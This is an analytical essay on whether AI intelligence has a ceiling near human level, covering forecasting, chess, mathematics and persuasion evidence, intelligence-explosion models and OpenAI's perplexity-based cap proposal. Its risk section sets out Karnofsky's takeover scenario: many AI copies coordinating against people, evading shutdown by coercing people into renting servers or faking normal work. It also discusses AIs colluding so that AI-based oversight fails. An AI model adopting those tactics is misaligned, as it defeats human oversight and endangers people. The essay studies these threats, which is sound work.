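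The project used the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question it equals 2(p − o)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave to "yes", and o is 1 if the answer was yes and 0 if it was no. A perfect forecast scores 0, and always guessing 50 percent scores 0.5. In the first year superforecasters averaged 0.25 and the others 0.37. A forecaster would get roughly these scores by always giving the correct answer a probability of 65 percent or 57 percent, respectively. Superforecasters were also more accurate about events 300 days away than the others were about events 100 days away.

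Sotala stresses that this threefold gain in range did not require an exponential increase in effort. Some superforecasters spent only a few hours a day on many questions, so they can't have considered vastly more possibilities than everyone else. He adds that people's mental simulations usually contain about three causes and six steps, perhaps because working memory is small, and that a machine could handle many more. Working in teams improved scores by a further 0.05 to 0.10 in the first year, although each member had to read much of the same material and could share it only by writing.

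These figures compare people with other people, so they show that ordinary forecasters were far from the limit but don't show whether superforecasters were. In the second year the superforecasters' average score fell to 0.07. Even a perfectly informed forecaster can't expect to score 0 on a question whose answer is still partly a matter of chance. If "yes" really has probability p, the best expected score is 2p(1 − p), which is 0.42 when p is 70 percent. An average of 0.07 therefore means that most of the second year's questions had fairly predictable answers. Since 0 is the best possible score, nobody could have beaten the superforecasters by more than 0.07 on those questions. Harder questions about more distant events might leave more room for improvement, or none. Political forecasts fall towards chance at three to five years, and nobody knows how much of this is due to human limits rather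 than to the events being unpredictable.

What counts as predictable also depends on who is predicting. Sotala's example is weather forecasting, which relied mostly on guesswork until meteorologists developed a theory of the atmosphere. People in 1850 might reasonably have thought tomorrow's weather was as unpredictable as a lottery draw.

He also cites evidence that greater ability still matters near the top of the human range, where the Swedish military's scores could not distinguish between men. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth followed more than 5,000 gifted Americans for decades. The table shows how many earned a patent.

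| Group | Share with a patent |
| --- | --- |
| General population | 1% |
| Lowest quarter of the top 1% in ability | 3.8% |
| Highest quarter of the top 1% | 7.5% |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 19% |

Schooling and choice of career may explain part of this, since high scorers are more likely to go into science. But the returns show no sign of levelling off among the most intelligent people, and Sotala sees no obvious reason why they should. He lists the size of the birth canal and the brain's energy needs among several plausible constraints on human intelligence, and neither affects how useful more intelligence would be.

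### Chess, where the gap has a number

Magnus Carlsen reached a rating of 2882 in 2014, the highest of any human. The strongest programs have ratings of about 3,600. Programs earn their ratings mostly against other programs, so the gap of 700 points or more is approximate. The standard formula converts it into a result:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the stronger player's lead in rating points, and E is that player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½. For a 700-point lead, E is about 0.98, which could mean 96 wins and 4 draws over 100 games.

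A group of grandmasters with a week for each move would do better against a chess engine, and might draw quite often, because avoiding a loss is easier than winning. At equal speed, though, the engine's margin over humans is about as wide as the scoring allows.

Chess also shows that a ceiling can be far above humans and close to the best machines. Most experts believe that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, and the top programs usually draw against each other from the normal starting position. If a perfect player scored 55 percent against today's best program, it would be rated only 35 points higher. Computers have calculated perfect play for every position with seven pieces or fewer. One of these positions takes more than 500 moves to win, and strong players can see no plan in most of those moves. This casts doubt on the idea that people can always understand a winning move once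 a computer shows it to them.

### Mathematics, from set problems to open ones

FrontierMath is a collection of problems that professional mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Its hardest level, Tier 4, contains research-level problems whose answers a program can check. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that the best AI score was about 5 percent when Tier 4 appeared in July 2025. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected set with 43 Tier 4 problems, in an update that addressed errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September, scored 97.6 percent on the corrected set, then solved the last problem no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between the best models.

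Few mathematicians, if any, could match that score alone, because the problems come from many specialities. The result shows breadth and speed that no person has. But every problem was written by a person who knew the answer, so the result can't show whether AI can find mathematics that people couldn't.

Open problems are a better test of that. Paul Erdős left more than 1,000 problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists on a website. In October 2025 OpenAI employees announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. Bloom replied that "open" on his site meant only that he knew of no solution, and that GPT-5 had found existing papers he had missed. In January 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao described a stronger case, in which AI tools had solved problem 728 more or less on their own and a computer had checked the proof. Tao also warned that the problems vary greatly in difficulty and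 that many have received little attention, so some may have stayed open for decades because few people tried them rather than because they are hard.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. A Lean proof leaves almost no doubt that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims and that the result is new and interesting. OpenAI cautioned that results without a formal proof could contain errors. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that the collection includes a proof of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, for one special class of objects.

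At release, a computer had checked the logic of some results in the manuscripts, while the rest still depended on human referees. Even if most of the 722 results hold up, their number is a poor measure of the room above humans. By the standard set earlier, a margin is wide only if a team of the best specialists could not close it with years of work. Some of the results may pass that test, but a competent specialist might have proved others in a month if anyone had asked. People do seem to have missed a good deal in mathematics, which is what the far-ceiling claim needs. How much remains to be found is harder to judge, because nobody has a list of the provable statements that are still unknown.

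### Forecasting and persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor, in their essay on AI as a normal technology, argue that few real-world tasks expose human limitations as badly as chess does. They believe people are already close to the limit in forecasting and persuasion. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams with simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

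Narayanan and Kapoor argue that much of the error in forecasting is irreducible because the events themselves are partly random. Suppose that, given everything anyone could know, a candidate has a 70 percent chance of winning. An ideal forecaster says 70 percent and expects a Brier score of 0.42, where lower is better. Someone who says 60 percent expects 0.44. These scores are so close that it would take hundreds of similar questions to tell the two forecasters apart reliably. But Narayanan and Kapoor assert the size of the irreducible part without measuring it. A mind that noticed more in the same polls, speeches and price data might justifiably say 90 percent where the best human could get no further than 70.

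By 2025, AI had narrowed the gap with the best human forecasters, but competitions had not settled how far it could surpass them. In that summer's Metaculus Cup, a tournament on a public forecasting site, a system from the British company Mantic finished eighth among several hundred entrants. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters still beat the best language model on the institute's own test. It extrapolated that models would catch up around November 2026, with wide uncertainty. The models it tested are now more than a year old. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to come close to good human teams, so catching up would not refute them. Their claim would hold up if scores clustered just above the human best, but not if AI clearly outperformed such teams.

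The evidence on persuasion is clearer. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026), a preprint from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions, and that they were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donations make this stronger evidence than most persuasion studies provide, because those studies only ask people whether their opinion has changed.

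This result counts against the idea that skilled people are near the limit of persuasion in general, but it is weaker evidence against what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. Giving to charity costs money, but many donors are glad they gave, so it isn't a clear case of acting against one's interests. A threefold advantage can also be small in absolute terms. For example, if a canvasser persuaded 2 people in 100, the AI would persuade only 6.

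An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), suggests where the advantage comes from. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with language models. Special training raised a model's persuasiveness by up to 51 percent, and instructions about how to argue raised it by up to 27 percent. The models persuaded mostly by filling their replies with facts and claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. No person can recall and type that much relevant material in seconds. This advantage in memory and speed counts towards general intelligence, but it is far from a superhuman ability to manipulate people without their noticing.

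These experiments answer part of the question that history left open, by showing that returns on this task did not stop at the level of the best human practitioners. But each conversation involved one person who was willing to listen, whereas a politician's opponents can refuse to talk, compare notes and hire their own persuaders, including AIs.

### Whether training on human text holds AI at human level

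Language models learn by predicting text that people wrote. Even before any further training, a model that did this perfectly might be more intelligent than people are, because predicting everyone's writing takes more knowledge than any one writer has.

A 2024 chess experiment showed that imitation can also remove mistakes. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained small models on online games between people. Models trained only on players rated up to 1000, or up to 1300, played at about 1500 when they always chose the move they gave the highest probability. Weak players often find the right move, and they blunder in different ways, so choosing the most likely move works like a vote. If 101 advisers are each right 60 percent of the time and make independent mistakes, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time.

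Voting helps only when the voters make different mistakes. If they all believe the same falsehood, the majority will be wrong too. The model that learned from players rated up to 1500 did not clearly outperform them, and the researchers attributed this to less variety in the games. Imitation can therefore make a machine better than the individuals it copies, but it gives the machine no obvious way to find ideas that none of them had.

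Reinforcement learning removes this restriction where results can be measured without relying on human opinion. The program tries many actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward. AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind presented in 2017, learned chess from only the rules and games against itself. It played 100 games against Stockfish, a leading program of the time, winning 28 and drawing the rest.

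Language models can learn in a similar way from problems with checkable answers. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero by rewarding correct final answers, without showing it any worked solutions at that stage. Its success rate on a difficult American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6 percent to more than 70 percent. But in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that when models had hundreds of attempts at each problem, the original models solved at least as many problems as the trained ones. Their results suggest that reinforcement learning made the models more reliable on problems they could already sometimes solve, but did not enable them to solve new ones.

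For practical purposes that difference may be small, since a model that finds a proof once in 10,000 attempts is of little use until training makes it reliable. AI systems have also beaten human records by generating many candidate solutions and scoring them automatically. In 2025 AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models propose programs and a computer scores them, found a way to multiply 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The general method that people had used since 1969 needs 49. The gain is tiny, but no human text contained the answer, so the system was not limited to what humans had already written.

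A limit near human performance is more plausible where only people can judge the work. A computer can quickly check a proof or a chess result, but no quick test exists for a good constitution or a wise career choice. Sotala makes a related point about social skills. A machine can learn chess by playing itself because it can simulate the game perfectly, but if it practises conversation against its own model of people, it will learn that model's mistakes and need outside data to correct them. Such data are plentiful online, and experiments on persuasion could supply more, though feedback on a long-term political strategy would still take years.

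### What a score of 100 percent leaves out

A benchmark, or standard test, can show that a machine has passed the human level on that test, but not where the limit of ability lies, because the people who wrote the questions set the maximum score. A bright child and a great mathematician may both get full marks on the times tables.

Such tests also create a false impression of slowing progress. Suppose ability rises by one equal step a year, and a test score depends on ability in the usual S-shaped way:

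score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the ability of the system, D is the difficulty of the test, and a is how sharply the test separates stronger systems from weaker ones. With a at 1 and ability starting level with the difficulty, yearly scores are 50, 73, 88, 95 and 98 percent. The yearly gains shrink from 23 points to 3, although ability grows at a constant rate. Someone who looked only at the scores might think the system was reaching the limit of intelligence. Faulty questions make this mistake more likely. If 5 percent of the official answers are wrong, a perfect system will usually score about 95 percent and appear to have stopped improving.

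The Epoch Capabilities Index uses a formula of this kind in reverse. Epoch estimates the difficulty of many benchmarks and finds the ability that would best explain a model's scores on them. Harder tests continue to separate the models after easy ones saturate, so the index has no fixed maximum. Epoch scores GPT-4 (March 2023) at 125.8, GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150, and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) at 167. The increase from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra works out to about 16 points a year, close to the rate of roughly 15 that Epoch had measured since 2024.

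So AI did not slow down on this measure while it was overtaking specialists on tests such as Tier 4. If human level were a natural stopping point, a slowdown might have appeared there. But this evidence is limited. Ord's growth equation implies that steady progress is compatible with almost any plateau that is still some way off. Epoch also set the scale by assigning round numbers to two models, so a model that scores 167 is not necessarily a third more intelligent than one that scores 125.8. The index has no score for a human team with years to work, and it relies on questions that people could write and mark. As the best models get nearly all of those right, the estimates at the top depend on fewer and fewer useful questions.

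### Why superhuman results may not add up

Most superhuman results come from tasks that a computer can score, such as chess, set mathematics problems and short conversations with a measurable outcome, because developers can train and test AI most easily on these. A computer cannot score how well someone runs a hospital or negotiates a peace treaty in the same way. A long list of tasks on which AI wins could therefore still leave out much of what people mean by general intelligence.

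Many goals also require several abilities at once. Suppose a project has 20 parts and fails if any one of them fails. A person who succeeds at each part 95 percent of the time completes the project about 36 percent of the time. A machine that always succeeds at 19 of the parts but succeeds at the other only 30 percent of the time completes the project 30 percent of the time. The machine is worse than the person at the whole project even though it is superhuman at 19 of the 20 parts. This fits the strange intelligence that Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect from AI.

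A program that is superhuman at a task on average can still lose to an opponent that exploits its weaknesses. In 2023 researchers trained an adversary program to find flaws in KataGo, which beats the best professionals at the board game Go. The adversary found an unusual way of encircling groups of stones that KataGo misjudged. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the technique and won 14 of 15 games against a program comparable to KataGo.

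The same arithmetic can suddenly favour the machine. If developers raise its success rate on the weak part from 30 percent to 95 percent, its success rate on the whole project rises by the same amount, while the person's stays at 36 percent. Someone who watched only completed projects would see the machine go from slightly worse than a person to far better after a single improvement, though it already had most of its advantage before then.

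Results from separate specialist systems can be combined more easily when estimating the limit of intelligence than when judging any existing machine, because a large enough mind could contain all the specialists. Such a mind would far outperform people at least on the tasks where the specialists do. Whether it would do so on most kinds of task depends on the many that nobody has yet found a way to score.

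## What a near or a far ceiling would mean for catastrophic risk

People who fear that AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity have described several ways it could happen, and only some of them require an AI far more intelligent than humans.

| Route to catastrophe | What it requires | Does it need a far ceiling? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One system out-plans every human opponent | Foresight or manipulation that nobody can match | Yes, and high returns to intelligence as well |
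| An AI quickly invents weapons that nobody can counter | More research than human teams could do in the same time | Not necessarily, because many fast copies might do the same research |
| Many fast copies of a capable system act together against people | Computing power, coordination and a way to avoid shutdown | No |
| People use AI to build weapons or run a dictatorship | Expert help on demand | No |

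A near ceiling here means a limit on the quality of thought. Someone who thinks extra speed would also achieve little should doubt the third route as well.

### A population instead of a genius

Holden Karnofsky argues for the third route in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022). He starts from Bostrom's idea that an AI might acquire "cognitive superpowers", such as making plans that no human could imagine. He finds this plausible but doesn't think AI would need such powers to defeat humanity. He asks whether AI systems with roughly human skills could succeed if they decided together to overthrow it, and leaves their reasons for doing so to other essays.

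His estimate uses a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Suppose that training the first human-level AI takes 10^30 calculations and that running it takes 10^14 calculations per second. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. The developer could instead run several hundred million copies for a year each, a number equal to 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population.

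Much smaller numbers would still add up to an enormous amount of work. Suppose a company runs one million copies, each thinking 20 times as fast as a human expert and working without a break. A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, and a year has 8,760 hours, so each copy does about 88 years of expert work per calendar year. Together, the copies do about 88 million years of expert work in that time, roughly ten times as much as all the world's full-time researchers, even if no copy ever has a better idea than a good expert could.

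The copies would have other advantages. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence* points out that human projects often have to wait for the one person who knows something, whereas an AI team could clone that member. The copies also would not get tired or ill. The essay suggests that such factors could make AIs several times more productive than equally intelligent people.

However, 88 million years of work would not produce 88 million years of progress, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate one another's efforts. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers and its progress grows with the square root of their number. Adding a million copies would then make progress only about 32 times faster. Since each copy also does 88 times as much work as a person, thinking would go about 2,800 times faster, but experiments would take as long as before.

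Having to wait for results limits what copies of an AI could do in fields that depend on slow experiments, perhaps including some weapons research. It matters less for breaking into computers, trading shares or persuading people, where an AI gets results quickly.

People could also try to switch off the servers. Karnofsky thinks a large population of AIs would find a way round this, for example by using money or threats to get people to rent servers for them, or by faking normal work on the servers they already had. He expects some warning signs, but compares the AIs to rebels who wait to attack until they see a chance of winning. This is the most speculative part of his argument, because each method requires many copies to keep a secret from people who are looking for it, and he doesn't estimate how likely any of his examples is to work.

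### Whose side the copies are on

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), reply that people would have AI as well. They accept that AI may come to process information far better than any human, but they think the relevant contest is between an AI with its own long-term plans and people using "short-term AI". By this they mean systems whose finished work people can judge, such as a program or a bridge design. They imagine a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers competing against one run entirely by AI.

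Barak and Edelman expect the second firm to have little or no advantage, because real events become unpredictable over long periods and a better mind therefore gains less from planning years ahead than from engineering. They support this with test scores from the Swedish military. Doctors averaged 7.4 on the nine-point scale, chief executives of larger firms 6.7 and members of parliament 6.4, yet the doctors earned the least. Like the other Swedish evidence, these scores can't show how much a mind beyond the human range would gain.

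Barak and Edelman's argument is about returns to intelligence, so it applies whether the ceiling is near or far. A reader objected that an AI needs only one long-term strategy that works, while Barak and Edelman would have to show that every such strategy fails. That demands more proof than their claim needs, since they claim only that they are more likely to be right than wrong. But if losing control is irreversible, even a modest chance that they are wrong matters.

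They also argue that long-term planning is hard to train. If an AI learns only from the final result, and one step in 100 leads to a dead end, about 37 percent of 100-step attempts will get far enough for it to learn anything. For 1,000-step attempts, the share is about 0.004 percent. Their 2022 claim that reinforcement learning had had very limited success outside games and other simple settings is no longer true. Ord credits reinforcement learning with much of AI's recent progress, at least on problems with checkable answers, and says the length of computer tasks that AI can complete has been growing exponentially or faster. But the benchmark he refers to has no tasks that take a person longer than 16 hours, far short of a plan that takes years.

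The main disagreement is about whether the AIs that help people would stay on their side. Karnofsky thinks a balance of power would fail if AIs everywhere, including those used for defence, cooperated with one another. Barak and Edelman think an AI trained to do well on each short task separately has no reason to develop a goal such as taking over the world.

Copying makes this question more important. Suppose each AI model has a 5 percent chance of turning against people in a crisis. If people rely on 100 models that fail independently, there is practically no chance that most of them will turn at once. If they rely on 100 copies of one model, there may be a 5 percent chance that all of them will. Real models fall between these two cases because developers use similar methods and data.

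### Whether a near ceiling would make AI easier to supervise

Some AI researchers think a near ceiling might help people keep control, because people could run copies of an AI system separately and still get useful work from them. People could also correct one system's goals before letting it interact with others, then use starting rules to shape how the group develops, as institutions shape a country.

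Others reply that containing a large group of such AIs would be as hard as containing one superintelligence. This seems right if the copies can communicate freely, but people might not have to let them. Copies that can't share what they learn are much less useful, though, and a company that isolated its copies might fall behind one that didn't.

Even if people could understand everything the copies did, there would be too much to check. If a reviewer could check ten hours of expert work in one hour, checking 88 million years of work would take 8.8 million years of reviewing. If people inspected one action in 1,000 at random, they would have a 63 percent chance of catching an AI that broke the rules 1,000 times, but only a 0.1 percent chance of catching one that did so once. They would need other AIs to do most of the checking, and would again have to ask whether those AIs were loyal to them.

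If the ceiling is close to human level, a person who happened to look at an AI's one harmful action could probably recognise that it was harmful, or understand another AI's explanation of why. If the ceiling is far above human level, an expert could study the same action for a month and see nothing wrong.

### How fast growth bends into a plateau

An intelligence explosion could make all of this more urgent. Ord warns that AI capabilities could outrun safety research, that one misaligned AI could corrupt all its successors, and that society would lose the chance to learn from moderately powerful systems. He also warns that a developer a few months ahead could gain an enormous advantage over its rivals.

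Economists' models of such an explosion often use the equation

dA/dt = kA^r,

where A is capability, k sets the initial speed, and r measures how much extra capability helps to produce more. Growth is exponential if r is 1. If r is higher, A becomes infinite at a definite date, which most people who use the model take as a sign that it stops applying before then. The table assumes that A starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate of 100 percent a year.

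| r | Time to double | Time to grow 1,000-fold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 10 months | 61 years |
| 1 | 8 months | 7 years |
| 1.5 | 7 months | Just under 2 years |

The three cases are hard to tell apart at first and completely different later.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2022) gives several reasons to expect slow growth, mainly that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems rather than the people working on them. Even a small decline in research productivity becomes large over many rounds of self-improvement.

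Extra researchers can outweigh this effect. In a model that Ord describes, AI does all the research and the supply of computing power is fixed. In that case

r = 1 + λ − β,

where λ measures how much additional researchers speed up progress, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, r is 1.2 and growth accelerates. If β is 0.8, r is 0.8 and growth is slower than exponential. So Thorstad needs to show that ideas get harder to find faster than AI can add researchers, which his drug figures alone do not establish.

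In this model, A is how efficiently AI uses computing power. Higher efficiency lets more copies run on the same chips, so Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. It could happen even if no AI ever thought better than a human.

Thorstad also cites evidence that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in tasks such as chess and weather prediction. The chess result depends on how gains are measured, because a linear rise in Elo rating is also an exponential rise in the odds of winning against a given opponent.

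Diminishing returns slow growth but do not necessarily set a ceiling. Even with r at 0.5, A eventually passes every level. In Ord's equation for growth that levels off at a plateau K, the percentage growth rate is k(1 − A/K). If A is 1 at human level, the rate has fallen by half when AI reaches that level if the plateau is at 2, but by only a tenth if the plateau is at 10. A marked slowdown near human level would therefore be some evidence for a close plateau, though a temporary shortage of chips or data could cause the same slowdown.

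These models also leave out the minimum time that Ord expects each round of improvement to take. In an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers double the speed of the computers they run on. The first doubling takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so their speed becomes infinite after four years. If no doubling can take less than three months, the researchers are 16 times faster after three years and nine months, and their speed then grows 16-fold every year.

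This growth continues until the AI nears a ceiling. If we ignore the slowdown just before that point, the AI would reach a ceiling at 1,000 times its starting level after about five and a quarter years, and a ceiling at a million times after about seven and three quarters. The second ceiling is 1,000 times higher but takes only two and a half more years to reach because growth is so fast by then.

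The height of the ceiling would also affect how much a lead matters. If capability grows 16-fold a year, a developer six months ahead has AI that is four times as capable as its rival's. If the ceiling is only twice the human level, the leader soon stops improving and has only the months before its rival catches up to use its advantage. A far ceiling therefore makes it more likely that one developer, or one AI, could gain power over all the others.

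### When a practical ceiling comes first

AI capabilities could stop growing at a practical ceiling long before they reached a physical one. Ord lists limits on chips, algorithms and data, and suggests that even with unlimited computing power, progress may level off on work whose quality no program can score. Barak and Edelman argue that if most gains come from larger computers, an AI could not improve itself very far by rewriting its own code. It would have to acquire more hardware, which is slower and easier to notice.

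Second Thoughts considers the possibility of a practical limit near human level, where going far beyond a talented person would require exponential searches and therefore enormous resources. It predicts a messy period of years, perhaps decades, in which AI is only modestly more intelligent than people, which would give them time to practise managing such systems.

A practical ceiling offers less safety than a physical one at the same height. Better chips would still let people run more copies, even if no copy became more intelligent. Someone might also find a new method that raised the ceiling, and by then there could be enough hardware to run millions of the improved systems immediately.

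### OpenAI's proposal for an artificial limit

OpenAI has proposed that people set a limit themselves. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, called for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". They argue that people could be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Under their proposal, the limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved, and developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI wants the test for the first threshold to focus on monitorability, or how well people can tell what an AI is doing.

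In a post on X quoted by NDTV Profit (2026), Altman called this "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had raised a weaker option, in which developers would agree on a maximum rate of progress per year. Limiting the rate only delays a much more intelligent AI, while limiting the level could prevent one for as long as the limit stayed in place.

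Altman and Brockman suggest measuring AI mainly by perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, in text it hasn't seen before. OpenAI reports its logarithm:

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

Here N is the number of tokens, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Lower scores are better. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published eight days earlier by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives scores for the company's models on its own computer code. The middle column converts these scores into probabilities, assuming natural logarithms.

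| Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | What Pachocki associates with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation (GPT-3.5) |
| 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning (GPT-4) |
| 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Further major abilities, which he can't predict |

Pachocki proposes that developers agree not to cross a common limit until their ability to monitor AI reaches a certain milestone. But International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, notes that he did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* questions whether rivals would accept the limit.

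The measure also misses a lot of progress. Perplexity describes a model after its initial training on text. Pachocki acknowledges that then teaching the model to reason step by step doesn't improve the score, even though it greatly increases what the model can do. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although they were released nearly three years apart. A cap just below those scores would have allowed almost everything OpenAI's models learned to do in that time.

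Scores from different companies are hard to compare because the companies divide text into tokens differently and train on different data. Microsoft showed that comparison is possible when a rival cooperates: it tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data with the same tokens and reported a score of 0.819. Mowshowitz still supports publishing the scores, as does Cotra, who now works at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

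Perplexity is also hard to use for limiting AI "relative to people", because people are worse at guessing the next token than even fairly small language models, so the score doesn't show how far a model is above humans in general. Nor does anyone know the lowest possible score, which depends on how unpredictable the text is. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 removes more than half of the avoidable error if the minimum is 0.65, but about an eighth if it is 0.30. OpenAI expects small gains near the minimum to bring larger leaps in intelligence, which would make it hard to choose a safe threshold in advance.

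A cap on how far AI may exceed people matters only if the natural ceiling is higher than the cap. If AI can't think much better than humans, a cap above that level would have no effect, so someone who is unsure where the ceiling is has a reason to support one, provided that developers can measure the right thing. A cap based on perplexity would not restrict the third route to catastrophe in any case, because a model's perplexity is the same whether a company runs one copy of it or a hundred million.
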